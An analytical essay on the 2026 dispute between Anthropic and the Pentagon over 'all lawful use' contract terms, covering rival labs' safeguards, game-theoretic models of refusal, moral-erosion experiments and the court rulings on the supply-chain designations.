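OpenAI's main answer to such doubts is its "safety stack", the technical controls around the model. These include classifiers, programs that screen each prompt and block any that seem to cross a red line. A classifier could block the analyst's query before the model answered it, whereas a lawyer could object only afterwards. OpenAI may also train the model itself to resist such requests.

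Mulligan argued that this made OpenAI's agreement stronger than Anthropic's, because usage policies by themselves "are not a guarantee of anything". Boaz Barak, who works on alignment at OpenAI, thought people at Anthropic had "unrealistic expectations for the contract stuff". The District Court later found that Anthropic could not see the Department's prompts, which gives both arguments some support.

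But OpenAI exaggerated the contrast when it said that other labs had "reduced or removed" their safeguards and relied mainly on usage policies. According to thezvi, who drew on private and public sources, Claude Gov could refuse requests, had classifiers that could block or flag them, and came with Anthropic engineers who helped the military use it. He also wrote that those engineers could monitor queries, which is hard to reconcile with what the court found. If OpenAI can really monitor the Department's use of its models and update its classifiers in response, it has more control than Anthropic had.

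It is unclear whether the contract guarantees that control. The Department may use the model for all lawful purposes, but OpenAI says it may block uses that cross its red lines. Tillipman asked which provision would prevail if the safety stack blocked a lawful use, and the answer is not in the published clauses. According to thezvi, both sides in the Anthropic talks cared so much about the "all lawful use" wording because they believed that, under it, designing a safety stack to refuse lawful requests would be illegal. If they were right, OpenAI agreed to a term that undermined its main safeguard.

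The Department has also shown that it dislikes model refusals. Tillipman reads Hegseth's January memorandum as covering technical limits on lawful military work as well as contractual ones. Contract records show that the Pentagon asked OpenAI for "minimal refusal rates" (Biddle, *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, 2026). OpenAI says the final signed version did not include the phrase (Direct Message News, *The Pentagon asked OpenAI for 'minimal refusal rates' in a $200M contract*, 2026). Altman told staff he hoped that having the best models would encourage the government to work with OpenAI "even if our safety stack annoys them," which suggests that the safeguards will last only while the models are good enough for the government to tolerate them.

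OpenAI relies on keeping its models in the cloud to prevent their use in fully autonomous weapons. It argues that such a weapon would need a model at the "edge", meaning on the weapon itself or on hardware close to it. Anthropic considered the same solution during its own talks and rejected it, because drones can connect to distant data centres and the Pentagon is working to move cloud computing closer to the fighting. Cloud-only deployment rules out weapons that must keep working when an enemy jams their connection, but a drone that stays connected could still get its targeting decisions from a distant server.

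OpenAI's last resort is to end the contract if the government violates it, but by then the military would already have used the model in the way OpenAI objected to. Tillipman adds that OpenAI has not said what kind of contract it signed. Under an ordinary federal contract, a supplier must typically keep working during a dispute and seek money later. Under the more flexible agreements the Pentagon often uses for prototypes, the supplier has only the termination rights it negotiated. Even strong termination rights might not help in wartime. She cites a Washington Post report that the administration would have used government powers to keep Claude if Anthropic had told the military to stop using it before a replacement was ready.

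### Did the refusal improve anyone else's terms?

Under the reported terms, Google gave the government most of what Anthropic had withheld. Google stated an intention about surveillance and weapons but kept no way to enforce it. It also agreed to loosen its filters at the government's request. xAI probably did much the same, though the evidence is limited.

OpenAI has a better claim to have secured similar protection by other means. Its amended surveillance clause covers the kind of data that Anthropic's talks collapsed over, and goes beyond current law. Bullock was confused about why the Pentagon would accept this just after trying to "nuke" Anthropic for requesting something very similar. A Pentagon official told Axios that the new language showed the dispute "was never about 'mass surveillance' in the first place", and accused Anthropic of pursuing "personal vendettas".

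Tillipman's explanation is more convincing. Anthropic reportedly wanted to keep the power to enforce its limits, whereas OpenAI left the interpretation of its own limits to the government. This would also explain why the Pentagon accepted Google's statement about surveillance and weapons, which came with an explicit denial that Google had any veto.

Anthropic's refusal very likely helped OpenAI get its amendment. The dispute had made purchased data a public issue, so critics knew what to look for when OpenAI published its first clauses. Altman reopened the contract within three days. He also had leverage, because the Pentagon had just banned the only frontier model working on its classified networks.

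Google did not benefit in the same way. OpenAI had asked the Department to offer every lab the same terms, yet two months later Google signed a contract that let the government request changes to Google's safety filters. By then the Pentagon had agreements with xAI and OpenAI, so it needed Google less. Anthropic's refusal did even less to strengthen limits on autonomous weapons. Of the terms that became public afterwards, only OpenAI's decision to deploy its models only in the cloud clearly goes beyond the Pentagon's existing policy on human judgment.

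## Why would a rival accept what another lab refuses?

A lab that accepts the "any lawful use" term can hope for benefits that outlast the contract, as well as the contract money. The money alone does not explain why OpenAI, xAI and Google signed, because the Pentagon's 2025 awards were worth at most $200 million to each lab and Anthropic was willing to lose its own.

Experience on classified networks is probably the most valuable of these. Claude was hard to replace because military staff had built so much of their work around it, and the labs that took over from Anthropic can now become hard to replace in the same way.

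Accepting may also earn a rival political favour. The administration that runs the Pentagon also buys software for civilian agencies and shapes how the government regulates AI. Trump's government-wide ban on Anthropic showed that a lab that quarrels with the Pentagon can lose far more than its military work.

A supplier may also influence how the military uses its model. OpenAI is relying on its filters and cleared staff to do this, and a lab that stays out has neither inside the Department.

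Accepting the contract mainly hurts a lab's relations with its staff, customers and the public. Few people can train a frontier model, and those who object can usually find work at a competitor. Leo Gao at OpenAI and Alex Turner at Google DeepMind criticised their employers' deals. Customers who dislike military work may cancel. If a lab drops a stated limit under pressure, its other promises, including those about safety, become less believable.

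These benefits and drawbacks depend on what other labs do. If every lab signs, classified experience gives none of them an advantage, and an unhappy engineer has nowhere better to go. If one lab refuses, it becomes the obvious place for that engineer to apply, but it leaves more government work for the others.

### Two labs and one demand

A simple game shows how much this matters. A government makes the same demand of two similar labs, and each must accept or refuse without knowing what the other will do. Each lab's payoff is a single illustrative number that combines money, reputation and anything else the lab cares about.

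| What the two labs do | Case 1: contract only | Case 2: customers reward the contrast | Case 3: government punishes a lone refuser | Case 4: joint refusal also wins a concession |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both accept | 100 each | 100 each | 100 each | 100 each |
| One accepts, the other refuses: accepter's payoff | 200 | 180 | 180 | 180 |
| One accepts, the other refuses: refuser's payoff | 0 | 160 | −140 | −140 |
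| Both refuse | 150 each | 150 each | 150 each | 250 each |

When the government's demand is tied only to a contract, two labs that both accept share the work, and each upsets some of its staff and customers. If both refuse, they give up the contract but keep their reputations, and neither falls behind the other. If only one accepts, it gets all the work and the other falls behind.

If its rival accepts, a lab gets 100 by accepting and 0 by refusing. If the rival refuses, the lab gets 200 by accepting and 150 by refusing. Accepting "dominates" refusing because the lab does better by accepting in both cases. Both labs therefore accept and get 100 each, although each would have got 150 if both had refused. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Promising each other to refuse would not solve it, since either lab could gain 50 by breaking its promise while the other kept its own.

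**Customers may favor a lone refuser.** Refusing may be worth most when a rival has accepted, because customers and job applicants who dislike the deal then have an alternative. Suppose this raises the lone refuser's payoff to 160 and lowers the lone accepter's to 180. A lab should now refuse if it expects its rival to accept (160 instead of 100) and accept if it expects its rival to refuse (180 instead of 150).

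The game now has two stable outcomes, and in each of them exactly one lab refuses. They are stable in the sense that neither lab could do better by changing only its own choice (a Nash equilibrium). Each lab would rather be the one that accepts, so whichever can commit first will sign and leave the other to refuse. If they must choose at the same time, they may guess wrong about each other. There is also an equilibrium in which each lab refuses with probability 2/3, where accepting and refusing have the same expected payoff (100 + 80*q* = 160 − 10*q*, where *q* is the chance that the rival refuses). Both labs would then accept one time in nine.

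Two labs with identical values and finances can therefore make opposite choices, so the split between Anthropic and OpenAI is not by itself evidence that either had stronger principles.

**Punishment.** Now suppose the government also takes 300 from a lone refuser, which cuts its payoff from 160 to −140. If its rival accepts, a lab gets 100 by accepting and −140 by refusing. If its rival refuses, it still gets 180 by accepting and 150 by refusing. Accepting is again better in both cases, so the labs are back in a prisoner's dilemma.

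A much smaller penalty would have the same effect. Refusing alone left the lab only 60 better off than accepting, so any penalty above 60 is enough. A government that doesn't know how much customers will reward a refusal may still prefer a large penalty, to be safe.

The penalty applies only to a lab that refuses alone. If the government took 300 from both labs after a joint refusal, each would end up with −150, and they would no longer wish they had refused together. But a government that blacklisted every leading lab would have no frontier models left, so the labs might not believe a threat to do that. The government loses much less by punishing one lab while the others are still selling to it.

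The game with these payoffs does not predict Anthropic's refusal after Hegseth threatened it. Anthropic may have expected a court to lift the penalty, or valued keeping the two restrictions more than the payoffs reflect. The actual penalties were also less certain and slower to take effect than a single deduction of 300.

**A concession.** The government may give way if nobody will sell to it on its terms. Suppose a joint refusal is then worth 250 to each lab, while the penalty for refusing alone stays in place. If the rival refuses with probability *q*, the expected payoffs are:

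- accepting: 180*q* + 100(1 − *q*) = 100 + 80*q*
- refusing: 250*q* − 140(1 − *q*) = 390*q* − 140

Refusing is better when 390*q* − 140 is greater than 100 + 80*q*, which simplifies to 310*q* > 240. So *q* must be above 24/31, or about 77%, and a lab that is only 70% sure its rival will refuse should still sign. Both labs refusing is now stable, and both prefer it, but both accepting is also stable.

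The larger the penalty, the more trust the labs need. With a penalty of 100 instead of 300, the threshold falls to 36%. With no penalty, refusing is the better choice whatever the rival does.

More rivals make a joint refusal harder. Suppose a lab has three rivals that decide independently, and if any one accepts, the government can avoid a concession and the labs that refused are exposed to the penalty. With the same payoffs, refusing is the lab's better option only if the chance that all three rivals refuse is above 77%, so each must be about 92% likely to refuse. Anthropic could not have counted on a joint refusal, because xAI had already agreed to the Pentagon's terms. Labs could become more confident that others will refuse by talking to each other, though competition law limits what they may agree to.

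### How does this differ from a race to build AI?

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a related problem, in which several teams race to build the first very powerful AI and can go faster by skimping on safety. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI works safely with probability *s* and causes a disaster otherwise.

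A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team wins safely, where *e* is enmity. When *e* is 0, a team does not care who wins, and when *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the *n* teams do not know anyone's capability, including their own. A team that lowers its safety *s* by a tiny amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*. Winning is worth *se* more to it than letting a rival win, so its expected gain is *εse*/*μ*. But it already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and if it wins, the risk of disaster is now *ε* higher, so its expected loss is *ε*/*n*. The gain equals the loss when *s* = *μ*/(*en*). If *μ*/(*en*) is 1 or more, teams take every precaution.

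With *μ* and *e* both at 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 1/2, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, each chooses 1/5, and the chance rises to 80%. Halving the enmity between two teams removes the risk. If two teams at full enmity learn their own capabilities, or everyone's, the risk rises from 50% to 67%, because a team that knows it is behind, or that a rival is close, has more reason to take risks.

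Racing teams choose how much safety to give up, so each can undercut the others slightly and start a gradual decline in safety. Hegseth instead fixed the amount in advance by demanding that labs allow the Pentagon all lawful uses. Allowing most of them was not enough, and a lab had no need to offer more than he demanded. Labs can still undercut each other on matters the demand leaves open, and Google's reported promise to adjust its filters on request may be an example.

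The race also has a single winner, whereas the Department signed with several companies. In the race, a disaster leaves every team with nothing, so even a selfish team has some reason to be careful. That reason is weaker when the risk is that the military misuses a model for surveillance, because the harm falls mostly on people outside the lab. And a government can change the payoffs by adding a penalty or making a concession, which no one in the race can do.

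Armstrong and colleagues found that the teams in their model were safest when they knew least. But information can also help, because labs hoping for a joint refusal need to know what their rivals will do.

"Racing to the Precipice" argues that the more a team dislikes the idea of a rival winning, the more risk it will take to win. Of the paper's points, this one applies best to government contracts, because a lab that thinks its rivals would make irresponsible military suppliers has a similar reason to sign.

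### "If we refuse, someone worse will do it"

That reasoning is common outside AI. In October 2016, members of Parliament wanted to suspend arms sales to Saudi Arabia over alleged war crimes in Yemen. Boris Johnson, then Britain's foreign secretary, replied that other Western countries would happily sell the arms instead, with fewer scruples. *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* (Falk, Neuber and Szech, 2019) gives his reply as an example of "replacement logic". Altman used a similar argument when he told OpenAI's staff that at least one competitor would do whatever the government wanted.

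Spelled out for an AI lab, the argument has six premises:

1. If we refuse, another lab will accept.
2. That lab will supply much the same thing, and about as soon.
3. It will be less careful than we would be.
4. If we accept, we can use our position to limit the harm.
5. Accepting has no side effects bad enough to outweigh this.
6. What matters is how much harm happens, not who contributes to it.

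If all six are true, the lab should accept. Some versions of the argument assume less. Christensen's *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm* discusses the "inconsequence argument", which assumes only that a sale leaves the victims no worse off than they would have been without it. The rival doesn't have to be worse, and the seller doesn't have to do any good. Christensen argues that this version often fails to justify arms sales to oppressive regimes.

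The Department found willing suppliers quickly but took months to replace Claude. Refusing can reduce harm even when a rival is likely to take the contract, because the replacement may start later or be less capable. Suppose accepting would cause 100 units of harm over a two-year contract. If the lab refuses, there is a 90% chance that a rival takes the contract. The rival starts three months late and, because its model is weaker, does 80% as much harm per month. The expected harm is then 0.9 × 0.8 × 21/24 × 100, or 63 units, so refusing prevents an expected 37.

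If the rival would instead do 30% more harm than the first lab because its safeguards are looser, the expected harm is 102 units. Refusing then makes things slightly worse, even with the delay and the chance that no rival takes the contract.

Anthropic's refusal probably gained little from delay, because what took months was moving work that Anthropic had been willing to do.

Any lab can say it accepted a contract because a less careful rival would otherwise have taken it, but the least careful lab would be wrong. The contracts were not exclusive, and xAI had agreed to the Department's terms before OpenAI did, so OpenAI could not keep xAI out by signing. OpenAI's decision would reduce harm only if its models took over some of the sensitive work that xAI's Grok would otherwise have done, and if its safeguards were stricter than xAI's in practice.

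**Can a supplier limit the harm from inside?** *The Morality of Substitution Intervention* develops this part of the argument for British arms sales to Saudi Arabia, on the grounds that a seller can restrain the buyer. This reasoning conflicts with the first premise, because if the Department can easily replace a lab that refuses, it can also replace one that signs and then objects.

*Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (Wei and Shu, 2026), written in response to the Anthropic dispute, argues that armed forces should treat commercial models as replaceable parts. The state would own the software that sends tasks to the models, applies restrictions and keeps the logs. For any system, the paper proposes asking whether the mission could continue if one supplier changed its policy or withdrew. The paper is a design proposal and reports no tests, but a military that followed it would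 leave suppliers with very little influence.

A lab has some leverage while its customer depends on it. In February, Anthropic had more leverage than any rival but still lost the contract.

In a 1975 essay, which appeared in Polish as *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (2003), the philosopher Jonathan Glover examined the argument that refusing a job makes no difference if someone else will take it. His main example is a scientist who thinks their country should not develop chemical weapons but takes a job developing them because someone else would otherwise do it. Glover noticed that the same argument would excuse much else, including working as a hired killer, since somebody is always willing to do that too.

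He still took the argument seriously, because he thought consequences were what mattered. He replied that the scientist had counted too few of them. Someone who turns the job down can do useful research instead, while the person who takes it might not have chosen useful work otherwise. A refusal on principle can also change what colleagues consider respectable, and it leaves the scientist free to campaign against the weapons without looking like a hypocrite. A scientist who takes the job and secretly works slowly has to keep up a lie for years, and may find it hard to stay honest elsewhere.

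Glover admitted that this does not always settle the matter. An obscure scientist with a large family and no other job offers may influence nobody by refusing, while someone as famous as Bertrand Russell would influence many people. Frontier labs are much more like Russell, since there are only a few of them and journalists report what they sign.

As a side effect, Anthropic's refusal very likely helped OpenAI get its March amendment. A lab that asks only whether the Department will find another supplier would overlook this.

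Side effects can also build on each other. Glover calls this a spiral and compares it to a run on a currency, in which each person who sells gives others a reason to sell. Each lab that accepts a term makes it look more normal and leaves the next lab with less bargaining power. Google accepted weaker terms after xAI and OpenAI had signed, which fits this pattern. A refusal can start a spiral in the other direction, but only if another lab follows.

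A lab's choice can depend on whether it objects to the outcome or only to contributing to it. In the contract-only game, where the contract is worth 100, suppose a lab considers AI surveillance of Americans so bad that it values it at −500. It expects its rival to accept, and believes the surveillance will happen if either lab accepts. If it objects to the surveillance whoever supplies the model, it gets 100 − 500 = −400 by accepting and 0 − 500 = −500 by refusing. It should accept, even if it values the surveillance at −5,000, because it expects the surveillance to happen either way. If it objects only to being the supplier, refusing gives it 0, and it should refuse.

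The philosopher Bernard Williams defended the second attitude. In one of his examples, a captain is about to shoot twenty villagers but will let nineteen go if a visitor, Jim, shoots one. Williams thought a theory based only on the number of deaths misses something about Jim's integrity. Amodei's statement that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree is closer to this view than to a calculation about what the Department would do next.

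Glover himself thought that an act which really changes nothing is not wrong, according to *Making No Difference* (2021), Pomona College lecture notes on his essay. But he separated acts that change nothing from those whose effects are too small to notice. In his example, a hundred bandits each used to steal one villager's lunch of a hundred beans. To ease their consciences, each now takes a single bean from every bowl. No villager would notice the loss of one bean, yet they all still go hungry. Glover concluded that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the harm.

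This applies when the Department uses several suppliers at once. If four labs' models each process a share of the data for a surveillance programme, no lab can excuse itself by saying its share was small. A lab could still say that the other three would have processed everything without it. Glover's principle about shares does not rule out that excuse, so the lab's case would depend on whether refusing would have delayed the programme, lowered its quality or had side effects.

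### Do people act on the excuse?

Economists have tested whether people become less scrupulous when they trade with others or when someone else can do the harm instead. In the best-known study, *Morals and Markets*, Falk and Szech (2013) let people choose between receiving money and saving the life of a healthy mouse. The mice were left over from animal research, and laboratories would otherwise have gassed them all, so the experiment saved some. Participants learned this only afterwards.

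In an experiment by Falk and Szech, 46% of 124 people who decided alone took €10 and let a mouse die. Others bargained in pairs, each with a buyer and a seller, over how to split €20, and the mouse died if they agreed. Of the 36 sellers in these pairs, 72% were willing to take €10 or less. In a larger market of seven buyers and nine sellers, the share was 76%, according to Discover's *Markets Make Us Less Moral*. Falk and Szech concluded that markets erode moral values.

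That conclusion has not held up well. People who decided alone chose once, while traders had ten rounds and counted as willing to kill if they accepted €10 or less in any of them. Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2020), in *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, separated the effect of the market from the effect of repeated choices. Participants could take up to 20 Swiss francs or let the experimenters donate 60 francs for a leprosy patient's surgery. In a single round, 41.2% of people outside the market and 41.8% of those in it would give up the donation for 10 francs or less. Over ten rounds, the shares were 69.4% and 74.5%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

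The difference came from repetition, and the market added little or nothing. Many participants refused the selfish choice in some rounds and made it in others. Bartling and colleagues suggest that people may treat a good choice in one round as permission for a selfish one in another. This may be more relevant to the labs than the original finding, because a government can make a new offer every few months and needs a lab to accept only once.

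Falk and colleagues tested the effect of being replaceable on 252 people. In one version, each person could take €10, and one mouse would die if they did. In the other, people decided at the same time in groups of eight, and if even one of them took €10, eight mice died. The share who took the money rose from 46.0% in the individual version to 58.6% in the group version. The increase was modest, but every group included at least one person who took the money, so all the mice in the group version died.

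Participants were more likely to take the money if they thought their own choice would make no difference. Falk and colleagues explain this with a simple model in which the money has a value of 1 and the deaths have a moral weight of *c*. Someone who cares only about consequences, and thinks there is a probability *p* that everyone else will refuse, takes the money if *c* is no greater than 1/*p*. At a probability of 25%, this person refuses only if the deaths matter to them more than four times as much as the money.

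Half of the group members thought there was more than a 10% chance that all seven others would refuse the money. Since 58.6% of people took it, the true chance was about 0.2%. More people would presumably have taken the money if they had known how little their choice mattered. Even so, Falk and colleagues estimated that about 14% would refuse whatever they expected others to do.

In another version of the experiment, people decided in turn whether to take €10 for themselves or have €15 donated to a charity for children with cancer. Once participants learned that someone before them had taken the money, almost none chose the donation. OpenAI and Google were in a similar position, since they signed after xAI.

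*Morals in Multi-Unit Markets* (Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman, 2024) reports the strongest result. In its markets, each trade cancelled a donation for measles vaccines. When each trader could make only one trade, 16% attempted deals that brought a tiny profit and did comparatively large harm. The share rose to 32% when traders could make up to three trades, and to 83% when any single trader could serve the whole market, so that nobody could prevent a trade by staying out.

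The same collapse happened in groups that Ziegler and colleagues had put together from people with similar, middling moral preferences, so a few ruthless traders taking over doesn't explain it. Traders still considered the trades about as inappropriate as people in the other markets did, but they made them anyway. AI procurement resembles this last market in one respect: a lab can copy its model at little cost, so one willing lab could in principle supply most of what the Department needs, if it has clearances and enough computing power.

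Other experiments found more restraint. In *Do Markets Erode Social Responsibility?*, Bartling and Weber (2013) set up markets with six firms, five consumers and five bystanders. Firms could sell a product that cost nothing to make but took 60 units from a bystander, or a harmless one that cost 10 units to make. Consumers got the same benefit from both. If everyone had been selfish, only the harmful product would have sold. Instead, the harmless one made up about 45% of sales, and its share did not fall over 24 rounds. Extra competition between firms raised that share slightly.

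In the published version of that study, with Lan Yao as a third author, Swiss consumers made the harmless choice 14 percentage points more often outside the market than in it. That suggests the market weakened their restraint somewhat but came nowhere near eliminating it. The firms in this experiment could profit from restraint because some customers would pay for it, as in the game where customers reward the contrast. The Pentagon wanted the restrictions removed, so a lab could earn such a reward only from its other customers.

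Social norms may also limit the excuse. An early version of *The Limits to Moral Erosion in Markets* (2017) reported that people did not use the excuse when a norm clearly condemned the selfish choice, but did when no norm existed. In the published article, Bartling and Özdemir (2023) wrote more cautiously that their data were consistent with a clear norm limiting the excuse. A norm is not always enough, since the traders in Ziegler and colleagues' experiment broke one they recognised. In the labs' case, people did not agree on the norm, because the Department and its supporters thought that a company *should* support every lawful military use.

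These experiments differ greatly from a company's decision about a military contract. The participants were mostly students deciding whether to accept small sums in exchange for a harm that few people would defend. A lab's executives answer to investors and employees, have months to deliberate and may sincerely believe that the contract protects their country. Falk and colleagues' participants also chose anonymously, and Bartling and Weber prevented firms from building reputations between rounds. Labs make these choices in public, which should strengthen restraint if staff and customers reward it. However, no participant in these experiments faced a buyer who could punish them for refusing.

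## How did punishing the refusal change the incentives?

A company that turns down a government contract normally loses that contract but can still compete for the next one. On the afternoon of February 27, Trump and Hegseth announced, a little over an hour apart, broader penalties against Anthropic that affected civilian agencies and private companies with no part in the dispute. Any lab considering a refusal now has to consider which of these penalties the government could impose again.

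### How far did each penalty reach?

Trump's ban covered the whole federal government, and he threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic did not help with the handover. The District Court recorded that the Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude at once. The regulator of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac also dropped it.

Under Hegseth's order, no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, the order barred a company that sold boots to the Army from paying for Claude to help run its website. The government's lawyers at first refused to agree to a court order against it, but later conceded that no statute gave Hegseth this power.

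The formal designations of March 3 were narrower and rested on two laws. The first, 10 U.S.C. 3252, lets the secretary keep a supplier out of the Department's national security systems, such as those used for intelligence, command or weapons. The second, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, lets an agency head bar an information technology supplier from the agency's contracts and the subcontracts under them.

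Suppose an aircraft maker sells the Pentagon a planning system that includes Claude, and also uses Claude to design airliners. The designations would require it to remove Claude from the planning system but let it keep using Claude for the airliners, whereas Hegseth's order would require it to end all business with either Anthropic or the military.

An order with no legal basis can still drive customers away while they wait to find out whether it is valid. Many companies could not be sure which rule applied. Judge Lin pointed out that the Department has broad freedom to choose its contractors, so it could have enforced Hegseth's order by quietly passing over companies that ignored it. Several law firms suggested that defense contractors reconsider their dealings with Anthropic, and more than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they were worried.

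### What did the courts decide?

Anthropic filed two cases on March 9. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, heard the challenge to the designation under the 2018 act, because the act sends such challenges there. Lin, in San Francisco, heard the rest.

On March 26, Lin issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that suspended Trump's and Hegseth's directives and the section 3252 designation while the case continued. The Department could still stop using Claude and switch to other suppliers.

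On April 8, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 act. The court accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm, but called this a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" and was more worried about judges managing the military's supply of AI during a war (Metz, *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*). So Anthropic had won a reprieve under one law, but the Department could still exclude it under the other. The Department reaffirmed the designation on June 3 (Foretek, 2026, *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation*).

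Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims in her final judgment on August 27. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for its public statements, and had denied it due process by punishing it without first giving it notice and a chance to respond. She also found that the designation did not fit the statute. Section 3252 concerns the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or otherwise subvert a system, and Lin thought this meant covert acts, which would not include a supplier openly insisting on contract terms.

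The Department had also skipped required steps. Section 3252 requires the secretary to consider milder measures and explain to Congress why they would not work, but Hegseth's letters to congressional committees did not discuss any. Department rules call for the under secretary for intelligence to write a risk assessment. Michael, who had negotiated with Anthropic over the contract, wrote it instead. Lin did reject Anthropic's separate claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers.

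On September 25, the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation under the 2018 act by two votes to one. The act covers the risk that "any person", not only an adversary, may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it so as to "deny" or disrupt its use. Judges Katsas and Rao used broad dictionary definitions, under which "manipulate" could simply mean to operate or control something skillfully and "deny" could mean to decline to allow it. They concluded that the designation could rest on "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it", according to *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in the case.

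Judge Henderson dissented because she thought Congress had been concerned with "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a risk as soon as it is willing and able to enforce limits that the Department considers unreasonable. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, also criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind.

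The wording of the act partly supports each side. "Otherwise manipulate" ends a list that begins with sabotage, which suggests the phrase covers only hostile acts. But Congress applied "maliciously" to only one item in the list, so it may not have meant to require malice for the others.

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Former CIA director Leon Panetta and other former security officials backed the request (Law360, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). The court had not decided on the petition by November 20, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably take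 the case. He noted that the full court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

### Did the government punish the refusal or the criticism?

The First Amendment protects a company that criticises the government, but it does not oblige the government to do business with a company that rejects its contract terms. The two courts disagreed about whether the company's criticism or its rejection of the terms had led to the penalties.

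Katsas accepted that Anthropic's advocacy was protected speech and that the exclusion seriously harmed the company, but he concluded that its refusal had caused the exclusion. Anthropic had campaigned for limits on AI since its founding, and the Department had still awarded it a contract in 2025. The Department also kept negotiating after Amodei published an essay in January 2026 that called for safeguards on AI weapons. It excluded Anthropic only when the talks broke down. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reprints this part of Katsas's opinion. Henderson did not decide the question, because she had already found that the statute did not authorise the exclusion.

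Lin reached the opposite conclusion with the same kind of argument. Anthropic's usage restrictions had been in place for two years, during which the government praised Claude and gave the company a high-level security clearance. Nobody in the Department had mentioned a supply chain risk until the dispute became public, and the penalties came the day after Amodei's public statement.

By Michael's own account, both Anthropic's refusal and the publicity mattered. In a four-page memo, he wrote that the risk from Anthropic grew when the company insisted on its terms, and that it had then begun "engaging in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". The memo was the only analysis behind the designation, and he wrote it on March 2, after Hegseth had already announced the result. It is still better evidence than the timing of events, which cannot separate the two factors because Amodei refused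 the demand and criticised it in the same statement.

The publicity probably mattered more for the broader penalties. A refusal to allow certain military uses could explain why the Department wanted Claude out of its own systems, which was all the D.C. Circuit had to consider, but not why the Office of Personnel Management also had to stop using Claude.

Lin's First Amendment ruling protects public criticism, so a lab that refuses quietly may have a weaker constitutional case than one that refuses publicly. But a quiet refusal is less likely to provoke such severe penalties.

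### How strong was the security case?

The Department had good reasons to worry about relying on Claude. Nobody can predict a model's behaviour from its code, and Anthropic trains Claude to follow written principles. Claude had refused some government requests, and Anthropic's question about the Maduro raid had left officials unsure whether the model would do what they needed. Katsas cited the "deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail, according to a Reuters report in Defense News. A military can reasonably change suppliers before such a failure happens.

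The Department also had a reason to do more than end its own contract with Anthropic. It also received Claude inside other companies' products, so ending that contract would not have removed Claude. Lin replied that this problem did not appear in Michael's memo and that ordinary procurement rules appeared to provide ways to deal with subcontractors.

Other parts of the Department's case did not hold up in court. Michael warned in his memo that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of an operation, and he repeated the warning in a declaration on March 17. He dropped it from his next declaration, a week later, after Anthropic had shown that it could not access a model once the Department was running it. The government's lawyers then argued that Anthropic might secretly corrupt a future model, but they conceded that its technology was no riskier than any other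 AI model whose workings are opaque.

The remaining reason was that the Department did not trust the company. A government can reasonably decline to buy software from a supplier it does not trust, but it needs more than distrust to treat that supplier as a potential saboteur. Michael seemed to think the relationship could recover. On March 4, the day after the formal designation, he wrote to Amodei in an email about the draft contract, "I think we are very close here."

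The Department could also use the security argument against labs that have signed. If Henderson has described the majority's rule correctly, the Department could call OpenAI's filters a supply chain risk once it found them unreasonable. OpenAI would then face the same threat for enforcing its red lines as Anthropic did for refusing to drop its restrictions.

### Which penalties could a government use again?

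| Penalty | Who had to stop using or buying from Anthropic | Position after the rulings |
|---|---|---|
| Ending or not renewing a contract | The agency concerned | Lawful, as both sides agreed |
| Designation under the 2018 act | The Department, and contractors in their work for it | Upheld; rehearing petition undecided on November 20 |
| Designation under section 3252 | Suppliers of the Department's national security systems | Struck down |
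| Trump's government-wide ban | Every federal agency | Lin ruled it unlawful retaliation and barred agencies from enforcing it |
| Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings | Every company that does business with the military | Struck down; the government conceded it had no statutory basis |

Hegseth never carried out his threat to use the Defense Production Act, so these cases did not test it.

If the D.C. Circuit's ruling stands, a government can lawfully exclude a lab from a department's supply chain because the lab refused a contract term. This is much less than Trump and Hegseth attempted, but it still matters because, in the two-lab game, a fairly small penalty made refusing alone the worse choice.

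A lab also has to survive until a court rules. Lin's first order came 27 days after the penalties, which is fast for a court. By then, several agencies had cut off Claude, and one Anthropic partner, with a contract worth millions of dollars a year, had moved its work for the Food and Drug Administration to a competing model. Anthropic told the court that full enforcement could cut its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars.

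Lin issued the final judgment exactly six months after the announcement, as Hegseth's handover period was due to end. By then the Department had moved most of its work to other models, and Lin did not order it to move any back. The designation under the 2018 act had stayed in force throughout. A lab can therefore lose the customer even if it wins most of its case. A smaller company might also run out of money before reaching a final judgment.

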